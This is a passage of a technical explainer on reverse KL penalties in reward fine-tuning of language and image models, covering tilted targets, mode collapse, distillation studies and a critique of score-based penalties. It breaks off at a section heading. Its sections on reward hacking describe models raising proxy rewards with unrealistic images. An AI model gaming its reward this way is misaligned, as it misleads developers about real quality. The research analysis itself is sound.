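# Mode seeking and training stability under reverse KL penalties in the reward fine-tuning of generative models

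## Reward fine-tuning and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Reward fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a developer takes a model that can already generate text or images, scores its outputs with a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The starting model has learned from a large body of existing text or images, and it produces similar material whether or not the result is useful. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large language model that has completed only this initial training. When given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model produces the right name and then continues with executive orders, gambling law and notes about the calendar.

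In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people, who compare pairs of outputs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they prefer. In other cases a program computes the reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on such automatic checks. When a prompt asked for a number of objects, the reward was one minus the relative error in the count. When a prompt asked for a sign with certain words, the reward fell with each character that differed from the request. Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%, and accuracy in rendering text rose from 59% to 92%.

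Reward fine-tuning trains a model on its own outputs. DeepSeek used one such algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), for its reasoning model R1, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to images. In GRPO, the policy (the model in training) generates a group of outputs for one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then changes the policy's parameters so that outputs with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable. The changed policy generates the next group, so once it stops producing an output, even a high reward for that output can no longer influence training.

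Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, reward fine-tuning can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the reward is only a proxy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on these grounds, since a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about images. Learned image rewards are accurate only near the preference data they were trained on, and a rule-based reward such as text recognition measures only one attribute of the image.

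The other fault is that maximising reward does nothing to preserve variety, which would be true even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that if one text has the highest reward, the policy with the highest expected reward produces that text every time. They argue that even if it were the best text, nobody would want a language model that could write nothing else. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a different problem when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that always repeats one correct answer has the same expected reward as a policy that keeps the whole variety of correct answers, so maximising the reward gives no reason to prefer either.

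The common remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from it. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL divergence for this penalty. Some recent work on long mathematical reasoning drops the penalty as too conservative. He et al. argue that the policy soon surpasses a fixed reference, which then slows learning and holds the policy back from good outputs that the reference rarely or never produces.

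### KL divergence and its two directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two distributions a and b over the same outputs,

KL(a || b) = sum over all x of a(x) [log a(x) − log b(x)].

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The first distribution supplies the weights in the sum, and so the order matters. With p for the policy and p_ref for the reference model, the two possibilities are:

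reverse KL: KL(p || p_ref), the average of log p(x) − log p_ref(x) over the policy's samples;

forward KL: KL(p_ref || p), the average of log p_ref(x) − log p(x) over the reference model's samples.

The reverse and forward KL can differ greatly. Suppose the reference model gives three outputs, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy produces only C. The reverse KL is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, even though the policy has abandoned 90% of what the reference model produced. The forward KL is infinite, because the reference model gives A and B some probability and the policy gives them none.

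Reverse KL is also the more convenient direction to estimate during training, since the policy is already generating samples. For text, a program subtracts each sampled token's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy, then sums the differences. For diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that the probability of a finished picture is intractable, so practitioners omit the penalty or replace it with a related quantity.

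Papers differ in which KL divergence they call "reverse". *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) follows the more common convention, in which forward KL has the fixed distribution first and reverse KL has the one being trained first. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, do the opposite, calling KL(p_ref || p) "reverse" KL and KL(p || p_ref) "direct" KL. One of their main results is that GRPO's penalty acts in effect as a reverse KL, which under the common convention would be called a forward KL. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the common labels but applies "zero-forcing", a term that usually goes with reverse KL, to the forward direction. Because usage varies, the only safe way to tell which direction a paper means is to check which distribution comes first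 in its formula.

### The penalised objective and the tilted target

With reward r(x) and penalty strength beta, the quantity that training tries to maximise is

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − beta KL(p || p_ref),

where E_p means the average over the policy's samples. A large beta makes departures from the reference model expensive, and a small beta makes them cheap. (Some papers invert the symbol. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), beta = 0 gives back the reference model.)

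It is possible to work out exactly which distribution maximises J. Writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one average:

J(p) = E_p[r(x) − beta log p(x) + beta log p_ref(x)].

Taking out a factor of −beta, and using the fact that r(x)/beta is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/beta), gives

J(p) = −beta E_p[log p(x) − log( p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/beta) )].

The expression p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/beta) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to one. Let Z be their sum, and define

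q(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/beta) / Z.

This q is the tilted target: the reference model's distribution, with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Replacing p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/beta) by Z q(x) in the line above leaves

J(p) = beta log Z − beta KL(p || q).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals q. The tilted target is therefore the unique optimum, and maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted target. The argument holds for any type of output, provided Z is finite, which a bounded reward guarantees. *DreOPD* (2026) works through it line by line for image models. When the model takes prompts, each prompt has its own tilted target.

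*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form of q to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, and remarks that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and the tilted target as the posterior. A neural network of fixed size cannot represent every distribution, but Dymetman shows that within any restricted set of policies, the one with the highest J is still the one with the smallest reverse KL to the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) add, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the gradients of the two quantities are proportional, so the equivalence holds throughout training as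 well as at the optimum, provided that training uses exact gradients.

The three outputs from before can serve as an example. Let their rewards be 0, 0.8 and 1.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted target, beta = 1 | Tilted target, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

At beta = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(0.8) = 2.23 and exp(1) = 2.72 gives 0.60, 0.67 and 0.27. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 1.54, gives the fourth column. At beta = 0.1, the factors are 1, about 2,981 and about 22,026. The reward gap of 0.2 between B and C now multiplies C's probability relative to B's by 7.4, compared with 1.22 at beta = 1. A, the reference model's usual output, has almost no probability under the target.

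The policy that produces only C has an expected reward of 1 and a reverse KL of 2.30 from the reference model. At beta = 1, its J is −1.30, compared with a best possible value of 0.43. At beta = 0.1, its J is 0.77, compared with a best possible value of 0.80. With the weaker penalty, the policy is only 0.03 below the optimum even though it never produces B, which has a probability of 29% under the target.

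Reverse KL therefore appears twice. KL(p || p_ref) is the penalty, which a programmer writes into the objective. KL(p || q) is the distance to the target, which follows from the algebra, and Korbak and colleagues say expressly that the two are different divergences. They also move in opposite ways. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so at beta = 0.1 the penalty term KL(p || p_ref) is 0 and the distance KL(p || q) is 4.64. At the optimum the first has grown to 1.38 and the second has shrunk to 0. Hence anyone who calls reverse KL "mode-seeking" in this setting has to specify which modes are at issue, the reference model's or the target's. (A mode is a separate region of outputs with substantial probability.)

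### Collapse, reward hacking and instability

Researchers use "collapse" for several problems that can occur during training, and the dispute over reverse KL is hard to follow without separating them.

In mode collapse, a trained model produces only a few of the kinds of output it could produce before. For images, a diversity score detects this by measuring how much pictures made from the same prompt differ from one another. For tasks with checkable answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves every problem in a set with probability 0.3 per attempt has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%, while one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has 50% on both. Dymetman cites several studies in which language models' pass@1 rose during reward fine-tuning while their pass@k for large k fell, sometimes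 below its level before fine-tuning. Pass@k doesn't detect every loss of diversity, though, because a model that keeps one method of solving each problem and loses five others still gets the same score.

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. He and colleagues show images from a model trained on a text-recognition reward, with legible words amid noise and blurred backgrounds. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports high scores for unrealistic, artifact-heavy images, across a wide range of rewards. Researchers can detect reward hacking by scoring the outputs with a held-out reward, one that training does not use. Liu and colleagues did this with four image-quality metrics on a separate set of prompts. Held-out metrics are proxies too, so steady scores on them are good but not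 conclusive evidence against reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues count lost diversity as a form of reward hacking, but one of their results is a reason to distinguish the two. When they trained on PickScore, a model of human preferences, without a KL penalty, the variety of the images collapsed but their quality did not fall, so a held-out quality metric alone would not have revealed the problem.

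Training instability appears during a run as spikes in the loss or the gradient, oscillation, divergence, or a sudden fall in reward. Researchers can detect it by tracking the gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient at each update, and the reward over time. In an experiment in *R³L* (2026), a GRPO run on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, levelled off at a reward of about 0.4, and its gradient norm jumped above 400 near step 190 as the run began to fail. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) defines "reward collapse" in reasoning models as accuracy at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more, together with outputs shorter than a set length. This criterion does not count modes. Gradient norms record instability better than they predict it, at least in pretraining, where *K2-Horizon* (2026) found that they gave little warning of a spike in the loss.

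These outcomes can occur together, but one does not imply another. If a policy moved steadily from the example's reference model to producing only C, its reward would rise from 0.34 to 1 without a dip, but it would end up producing only one of the three outputs. Conversely, *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) describes a simulated running robot whose training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, never recovered from a single spike in the learning rate. The failure had nothing to do with modes, and two other algorithms withstood the same disturbance.

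Papers disagree about whether the KL penalty helps or harms diversity and stability. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes KL regularisation as the standard way to preserve diversity in image models, though it somewhat hinders learning new content. Anil and colleagues cite earlier work in which training diffusion models at large scale without the KL term was unstable. Others argue that reverse KL causes lost diversity and unstable runs because it is mode-seeking. For that to be right, the direction of the divergence would have to make the policy drop modes that the tilted target contains, and losing those modes would have to cause the spikes and sudden falls in reward. Alternatively, the target may already have lost those modes at the chosen reward and beta, or the instability may come from how trainers compute the penalty and its gradient.

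## What mode seeking means and when it occurs

The idea that reverse KL is mode-seeking is older than reward fine-tuning. It comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics that approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one, usually the one with the smallest reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) takes the idea from a 2005 report by Tom Minka and describes mode seeking as a tendency to concentrate on one likely mode and ignore the others.

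The same formulas apply in several settings, so below p is the distribution that training adjusts, and t is the target, the fixed distribution that p should match. t can be the reference model or the tilted target. In distillation, it is a large "teacher" model whose output probabilities a smaller "student" learns to reproduce. Much of the evidence comes from distillation, where researchers choose the target directly and there is no reward to complicate the results.

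### The cost of an omitted mode

Each output x contributes p(x) [log p(x) − log t(x)] to the reverse KL, KL(p || t). This contribution goes to zero as p(x) does, so outputs that the model never produces add nothing to the sum, however probable they are under the target. But if the model still produces x as t(x) approaches zero, the contribution grows without limit. Minimising reverse KL therefore forces p to zero wherever t is zero, a property known as zero-forcing.

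In the forward KL, KL(t || p), each output x contributes t(x) [log t(x) − log p(x)]. The sum is infinite if the target produces an output that the model does not, and outputs that only the model produces add nothing, which is the opposite of the reverse KL.

Omitting a mode raises the reverse KL indirectly, because probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose a reference model has two separate modes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy puts all its probability on the first without changing the relative probabilities within it. Each output in that mode then has 1/0.9 times its reference probability, so the log-ratio is the same for every sample and the reverse KL is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the policy puts everything on the second mode instead, the reverse KL is −log 0.1, or 2.303 nats. The forward KL is infinite in both cases.

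The costs of losing the second mode only in part are as follows.

| Policy's probability on the second mode | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.367 |
| 0.000001 | 0.105 | 1.056 |
| 0 | 0.105 | infinite |

Under reverse KL, the penalty has already reached about two thirds of its maximum when the mode's probability falls to 1%, and losing the mode entirely adds only 0.034 nats more. Under forward KL, each further tenfold fall adds about 0.23 nats. The penalty becomes infinite only at a probability of exactly zero, which a network with a softmax output never quite reaches, so in practice forward KL heavily penalizes nearly losing a mode but does not prevent it.

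Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, split reverse KL into two parts:

KL(p || t) = −sum of p(x) log t(x) + sum of p(x) log p(x).

The first part is smallest when p puts everything on the target's single most probable output. The second is the negative of p's entropy, which measures how spread out p is, so it is smallest when p is uniform. Li and colleagues give the first part a weight of λ and the second a weight of 1 − λ, and show that the best p is proportional to t raised to the power λ/(1 − λ). With λ = 2/3 the power is 2, so if each mode in the example were a single output, 0.9 and 0.1 would become 0.988 and 0.012. In ordinary reverse KL the weights are equal and the power is 1, so the best p is the target itself, and at that optimum the entropy part exactly offsets the mode seeking of the first part. A mode can therefore go missing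 only if something prevents p from reaching the optimum.

### Models that cannot represent the target

The textbook example of such an obstacle is a single Gaussian that has to match a target with two peaks. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) uses this example to explain language model distillation, with a one-peaked student and a two-peaked teacher.

Suppose a target has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian with the smallest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.16. This is mode covering, and its drawback is that the Gaussian is densest at 0, between the peaks, where its density is about 28 times the target's. The Gaussian with the smallest reverse KL sits almost exactly on one peak.

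| Fitted Gaussian | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred between the peaks | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Narrow, on one peak | 0.69 | 8.3 |

Neither Gaussian is a good fit, and the direction of the divergence only settles which kind of error is cheaper.

The narrow Gaussian's reverse KL of 0.69 is −log 0.5, the negative logarithm of the weight of the peak it covers. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, a paper on video generators, prove the general result for targets whose modes do not overlap. Let the target be a mixture of components t_1, ..., t_K with weights π_1, ..., π_K, and suppose that the model can represent any one component but no combination of them. Then

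KL(t_j || t) = −log π_j,

and the component with the smallest reverse KL is the one with the largest weight.

At any output of component j, every other component has zero density, so t(x) = π_j t_j(x) and log t_j(x) − log t(x) = −log π_j. The reverse KL is the average of this difference over outputs of component j, so it also equals −log π_j, which is smallest for the component with the largest weight. Forward KL cannot be used to rank the components because it is infinite for each of them.

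Real models rarely match a component perfectly, and Zhang and colleagues also give a version for any p that stays within the region of component j:

KL(p || t) = KL(p || t_j) − log π_j.

The model now settles on the heaviest component unless it fits a lighter one better by more than the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that margin is log 9, or 2.2 nats. This is small for an image or a video, whose KL divergence accumulates over many thousands of values, so a restricted model may well settle on the mode that is easiest to imitate rather than the most common one.

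Reverse KL does penalise missing modes, through the term −log π_j, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that it never does is too strong. With three components of weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.69 nats for covering only the first, 0.22 for covering the first two, and zero for covering all three. A model that can add a mode always lowers its reverse KL by doing so, though the reduction is small when the mode is small. Dropping a mode with 1% of the probability increases reverse KL by 0.01 nats.

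### Models that can represent the target

All of these results depend on a model too restricted to match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues compared restricted and flexible models in simulation. When they fitted a Gaussian, which has only two parameters, reverse KL led to a fit on one peak and forward KL to a fit spread over the whole target, as textbooks describe. They then fitted a categorical distribution, which can take any shape because it has a separate probability for each outcome. By step 400, it had reproduced a target with several peaks under both reverse and forward KL. They conclude that the usual intuitions hold only when the best available fit still has a KL divergence above zero.

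This is because both divergences are zero only when p equals t, so a model that can match the target has the same optimum under either. *SelecTKD* (2025) adds that reverse KL is strictly convex in p. It therefore has no second stationary point with a missing mode among distributions that give every outcome some probability.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to first order when the student is close to the teacher. In the two-mode example, a policy with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11 has a reverse KL of 0.00054 and a forward KL of 0.00052. They infer that the choice of direction matters only if the student cannot represent the teacher or starts far from it.

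### Modes that the policy no longer visits

Starting far from the target is a separate problem from limited capacity. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem for video generators. Reverse KL is an average over the student's own samples, so once the student has dropped a mode, no samples come from that region and the gradient contains nothing that would bring the mode back.

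A categorical distribution shows how the signal fades. Suppose that a softmax turns one adjustable score z_i for each outcome into the probability p_i. Differentiating the two divergences with respect to z_i gives

reverse KL: p_i [log(p_i / t_i) − KL(p || t)];

forward KL: p_i − t_i.

The reverse gradient carries a factor of p_i, so it shrinks as the model's probability of the mode falls. Suppose the target is again 0.9 and 0.1, each mode is a single outcome, and the model's probability of the second mode has fallen to one in a million. The reverse gradient for that mode's score is about −0.0000116, and the forward gradient is about −0.1, roughly 8,600 times as large.

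An exact gradient, however small, would eventually restore the second mode. But training estimates the gradient from samples, and with 32 samples in a batch, only about one batch in 31,000 would include that mode. In every other batch, all samples have the same log-ratio of 0.105. If the algorithm subtracts the batch average, as many do to reduce noise, the estimated gradient from those batches is zero.

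Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, show that training on reverse KL can lose a mode even when the model could represent the whole target. Their target was two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, with one third and two thirds of the probability. They first trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes simple noise into a more complex distribution. The flow learned both clouds when their centres were 5 units apart. When the centres were 6.2 units apart, the flow began to form two clouds but ended up with only one.

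They repeated the experiment with a model of the same form as the target, a mixture of two Gaussians. When the means and weights were both trainable, one component settled on one of the target's clouds and the other component's weight went to zero. When the weights were fixed at their correct values, both components moved to the same cloud. This is consistent with the convexity result, because reverse KL is convex in the probabilities but not in the means and weights that training adjusts. A collapsed model can therefore be a stable point of training.

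In Soletskyi and colleagues' analysis, whether training collapses depends on the distance between the modes and on the starting point. Collapsed states are stable only when the modes are further apart than a critical distance, which fell in their experiments as the number of dimensions rose. Beyond that distance, with fixed weights, restarting from a different random seed can avoid collapse. Collapse can also be temporary. When they trained the weights with the modes somewhat closer together, one component almost vanished and then recovered, after a delay that grew exponentially with the square of the distance. Anyone who stopped the run during that delay would see a collapsed model, even though training was moving towards an optimum with both modes.

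*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies annealing as a remedy for mode collapse in Gaussian mixtures of this kind. Training begins with a flattened version of the target, in which the modes merge, and gradually sharpens it.

Reward fine-tuning starts from a better position than these experiments do. In variational inference, the model usually begins with no information about where the modes are, whereas a policy begins as a copy of the reference model and samples each of its modes at the same rate. The policy can still lose or miss a mode in two ways. Updates may push the mode's probability so low that it no longer appears in the batches, or the tilted target may give substantial probability to outputs that the reference model rarely produces. If such an output appears once in 100,000 samples, a run that draws 10,000 samples for a prompt has about a 90%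 chance of never seeing it.

### Which account fits large neural networks

Researchers disagree about whether mode seeking occurs in language models. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue from theory and experiments that neither mode seeking nor the corresponding tendency of forward KL appears in distillation. On their account, the two directions share an optimum and both reach it after enough passes through the data, although practical training rarely lasts that long. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) replies that this equivalence assumes exact optimisation and a student with enough capacity, and that neither is common when the vocabulary is large and the student is much smaller than the teacher. The two papers agree about the optimum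 but disagree about how relevant it is to a real run that stops short of it.

Zucchet and Linderman think a single Gaussian is a poor guide to language models, because a language model gives every token a probability at each step and so can represent as many modes as there are tokens for any one context. Its limits come from using the same weights for every context. The two instead study a toy language model in which one weight matrix turns a random vector for each context into probabilities for 64 tokens. With few contexts, the student matched the teacher, and its entropy was almost the same under forward and reverse KL. With more contexts, forward KL raised the student's entropy above the teacher's and reverse KL lowered it, as the mode-seeking account predicts.

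With even more contexts, or with a teacher that spread its probability over many tokens, reverse KL raised the entropy too. Li and colleagues' two-part formula helps explain why. When the teacher is nearly uniform, the first part hardly changes with p, so the entropy part dominates. Limited capacity alone is therefore not enough to make reverse KL concentrate a distribution.

Zucchet and Linderman also distilled three Qwen3 models of increasing size into a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For every teacher, reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, whether the training texts came from the student or the teacher. The direction of the KL had two to three times as large an effect as the source of the texts. These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Wu and colleagues, that the direction makes no practical difference.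 But they don't directly show that the student lost modes, because Zucchet and Linderman measured the average entropy of the next token, which a student can lower by sharpening every mode without dropping any.

In another experiment, the teacher was the student itself, given extra information about how to solve the task, and it was updated along with the student. Reverse KL then made the entropy collapse, because each loss of entropy carried over to the next teacher. A frozen reference model prevents this particular feedback loop.

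The restricted-model account seems to fit distillation better than reward fine-tuning. A student with 0.6 billion parameters may be unable to match a much larger teacher, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a four-step video generator is similarly restricted compared with its 50-step teacher. In reward fine-tuning, the policy normally has the same architecture and starting weights as the reference model, so it can represent the reference. Nobody has shown in general that it can also represent the tilted target, but it does not face the size gap that a small student does.

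The explanation based on missing samples is more plausible here. When the penalty is weak, the tilted target can be far from the starting point. If this explanation is correct, the direction of the penalty is only partly responsible, because a high reward also cannot influence training if the policy no longer produces the output that would earn it, whatever the penalty.

### What the penalty does on its own

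In the penalty KL(p || p_ref), the target is the reference model. The policy starts as a copy of that model, so it can match the target exactly, and the penalty's minimum is the reference model with all of its modes. At the first step of training, the penalty and its exact gradient are both zero. If every output had the same reward, the policy would already be optimal, and reverse KL would not cause it to drop any modes.

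Once rewards differ, the optimum moves to the tilted target, where the probability a mode keeps depends on the rewards and on beta. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every output some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but the conclusion goes too far, because that probability can be tiny. In the earlier example, output A keeps a probability of only 0.0002 at beta = 0.1.

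The penalty is also weak at bringing back a mode that the policy has lost. Suppose the reference model gives two modes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards have pushed the policy's probability for the second mode down to one in a million, and training continues with the penalty alone. The optimum is now the reference model, but returning to it fully would reduce the penalty by only 0.105 times beta, and the gradient towards it starts at about 0.0000116 times beta.

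## The case against reverse KL in one-step image generators

The most direct criticism of reverse KL comes from work on one-step image generators. These generators turn a random vector and a prompt into an image in a single pass through a network, whereas a diffusion model typically needs 20 to 50 passes. Developers usually make a one-step generator by distilling a diffusion model, which can then serve as the reference when they fine-tune the generator on a reward.

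*Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) was the first attempt to fine-tune one-step image generators on human preferences, and it used a reverse KL penalty. In *David and Goliath*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that this penalty was a mistake and proposed another.

### A KL penalty without probabilities

A one-step generator gives no probability for its images, so we cannot estimate the reverse KL by subtracting log-probabilities, as we do for text. Luo uses scores instead. The score of a distribution at an image is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the pixels, which points towards small changes that would make the image more probable. A diffusion model learns the scores of noisy images as it learns to remove noise.

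Luo adds noise to the generator's images and compares them with equally noisy images from the reference. If p_t and p_ref,t are the two distributions at noise level t, the penalty is

integral over t of w(t) KL(p_t || p_ref,t),

where w(t) sets the weight of each noise level. Luo calls this the integral KL. The noise is there because clean images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, which makes their scores hard to estimate.

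The gradient of this penalty needs no probabilities. At each noise level, the KL is the average of log p_t(x_t) − log p_ref,t(x_t) over the generator's noisy images x_t. A change in the generator's parameters moves those images, and the log-ratio changes at a rate given by the difference between the two scores. The change also alters the function log p_t itself, but that effect averages to zero because probabilities must still sum to one. With s_t and s_ref,t for the scores and θ for the parameters, the gradient is the average of

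w(t) [s_t(x_t) − s_ref,t(x_t)] ∂x_t/∂θ.

The reference diffusion model supplies s_ref,t. For s_t, Luo trains an auxiliary network, the "teaching assistant", which starts as a copy of the reference model and learns to remove noise from the generator's images. Training alternates between updating this network and the generator. If the auxiliary network falls behind the generator, the penalty's gradient will be wrong even if the divergence is a good choice.

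### The charge and the proposed replacement

Luo and colleagues describe KL divergence as "notorious for mode-seeking behavior". They say that it makes Diff-Instruct++ collapse easily onto modes such as painting-like images, which earn a high reward but lack diversity. Their own method, Diff-Instruct\*, replaces the KL at each noise level with a distance between scores:

integral over t of w(t) E[ d( s_t(x_t) − s_ref,t(x_t) ) ].

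Here d can be the squared length of the difference. Luo and colleagues prefer the pseudo-Huber distance,

d(y) = sqrt(||y||² + c²) − c,

which behaves like a squared length when the gap y is small compared with the constant c, and like a plain length when it is large. They claim that the new penalty substantially improves both performance and stability.

They expect more diversity because score-based divergences preserved it in earlier work on distillation. It is not obvious why these divergences should do so. The noisy images x_t still come from the generator, as they do under reverse KL, so a region the generator no longer covers contributes no samples at low noise levels.

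The earlier reference model has two modes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy drops the smaller mode and reproduces the larger one exactly, the log-ratio between policy and reference is the same at every image the policy produces. The score difference is the gradient of that log-ratio, so it is zero. On clean images, losing the mode therefore gives a reverse KL of 0.105 nats but a score-based penalty of zero. The score-based penalty becomes positive only when there is enough noise for the two modes to overlap.

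The reverse KL and squared score penalties are closely related. If noise enters at a rate G(t)², then KL(p_t || p_ref,t) falls at a rate of G(t)²/2 times the average squared score difference. Integrating this rate over time gives the KL on clean images, provided the noise eventually erases everything. A squared score penalty with weights w(t) = G(t)²/2 is therefore equal to the ordinary reverse KL. For example, take two Gaussians with variance 1 and means a distance a apart. When the noise has added a variance of t, the squared score difference is a²/(1 + t)². Half its integral from zero to infinity is a²/2, which is the KL between the original Gaussians.

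(The squared velocity penalty used with flow models belongs to the same family.)

Diff-Instruct\* differs from reverse KL in that it uses different weights, uses pseudo-Huber as its preferred distance, and treats the sampling distribution as fixed when differentiating. Each of these differences could change how training behaves, but it isn't obvious that any of them makes the penalty mode-covering. Distillation methods built on other f-divergences change the weight given to neglected regions more directly.

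### The comparison at equal coefficients

Luo and colleagues tested the penalties on a one-step version of SDXL, a text-to-image model with 2.6 billion parameters. They used PickScore as the reward and scored the results on the Parti prompt set with PickScore and ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences.

They also used classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the reference model's score with the prompt and its score without it. Guidance makes images sharper and more faithful to the prompt, but somewhat less diverse. It can enter training as an extra reward or as a change to the reference model. Luo had shown that the two routes give the same gradient under the KL penalty, but they differ under the score-based penalty.

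The table gives the results with a guidance coefficient of 7.5. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on prompts from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

| Penalty | Guidance enters as | Reward coefficient | ImageReward | PickScore | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | either | 0 | 1.058 | 0.2253 | 21.62 |
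| KL | either | 100 | 1.061 | 0.2260 | 21.42 |
| Score-based | extra reward | 100 | 1.082 | 0.2263 | – |
| Score-based | changed reference | 0 | 1.049 | 0.2273 | 18.84 |
| Score-based | changed reference | 100 | 1.067 | 0.2304 | 19.09 |
| Score-based, longer training | changed reference | 100 | 1.140 | 0.2331 | 21.15 |

At a reward coefficient of 100, both score-based versions beat KL on both preference scores. With guidance as an extra reward, the PickScore advantage is 0.0003. Moving the guidance into the reference model adds another 0.0041, though it lowers ImageReward. Most of the PickScore improvement therefore comes from an interaction between the penalty and the guidance.

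FID seems a better test for collapse, since a model that makes only paintings should match photographs badly. KL's FID is worse than the score-based penalty's by 2.33 points with the reward and by 2.78 without any explicit reward, so the gap seems to arise in distillation with guidance. Adding the reward improved FID slightly under KL and worsened it slightly under the score-based penalty, the opposite of what one would expect if KL were letting the reward pull the generator into a few high-scoring modes. KL could still be at fault, but in copying the reference rather than in reward fine-tuning. The gap also nearly disappears with longer training, when the score-based model's FID rises to 21.15.

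FID is a poor test for lost modes because it combines image quality and variety in a single score. Luo and colleagues' starting generator had an FID of 15.80, better than any of the fine-tuned versions.

### Where the painting-like images come from

The KL model's PickScore is the lowest of the models trained with a reward coefficient of 100, and only 0.0007 above that of the KL model trained without an explicit reward. The reward appears to have changed this model very little, whereas a collapse onto high-reward paintings should have given it a high score.

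On HPSv2.1, another preference score, the KL model scored higher than the score-based model on prompts for photographs (28.21 to 27.95) and lower on prompts for paintings (29.61 to 30.10). These results give no sign that the KL model is worse at photographs, but a preference score does not measure realism, so its photographs could still look painted.

The visual evidence in *David and Goliath* is also mixed. Luo and colleagues find over-saturated colours in images from the KL model, but also in images from a model distilled with a score-based divergence and no explicit reward. They also note that the original SDXL easily produces painting-like images. If the reference model already favours that style, a generator that shares it has not necessarily lost anything.

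Luo's earlier paper, *Diff-Instruct++*, had a simpler explanation, which was that a large reward coefficient made the images more like paintings, with brighter colours. Luo advised researchers to choose the coefficient carefully. The experiments used ImageReward as the training reward, and with PixelArt-α as the reference model, raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 to 10 raised the ImageReward score from 0.74 to 0.85 to 1.24. An appendix to *David and Goliath* reports that a very large reward coefficient also gives unrealistic, painting-like images under the score-based penalty.

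The same symptom appears under both penalties when the reward is strong enough. The reward model's preference for paintings may have shifted the tilted target towards them. This could also be reward hacking, if people would not share that preference. Neither explanation requires the generator to have missed a mode of its target.

### Whether the new penalty made training more stable

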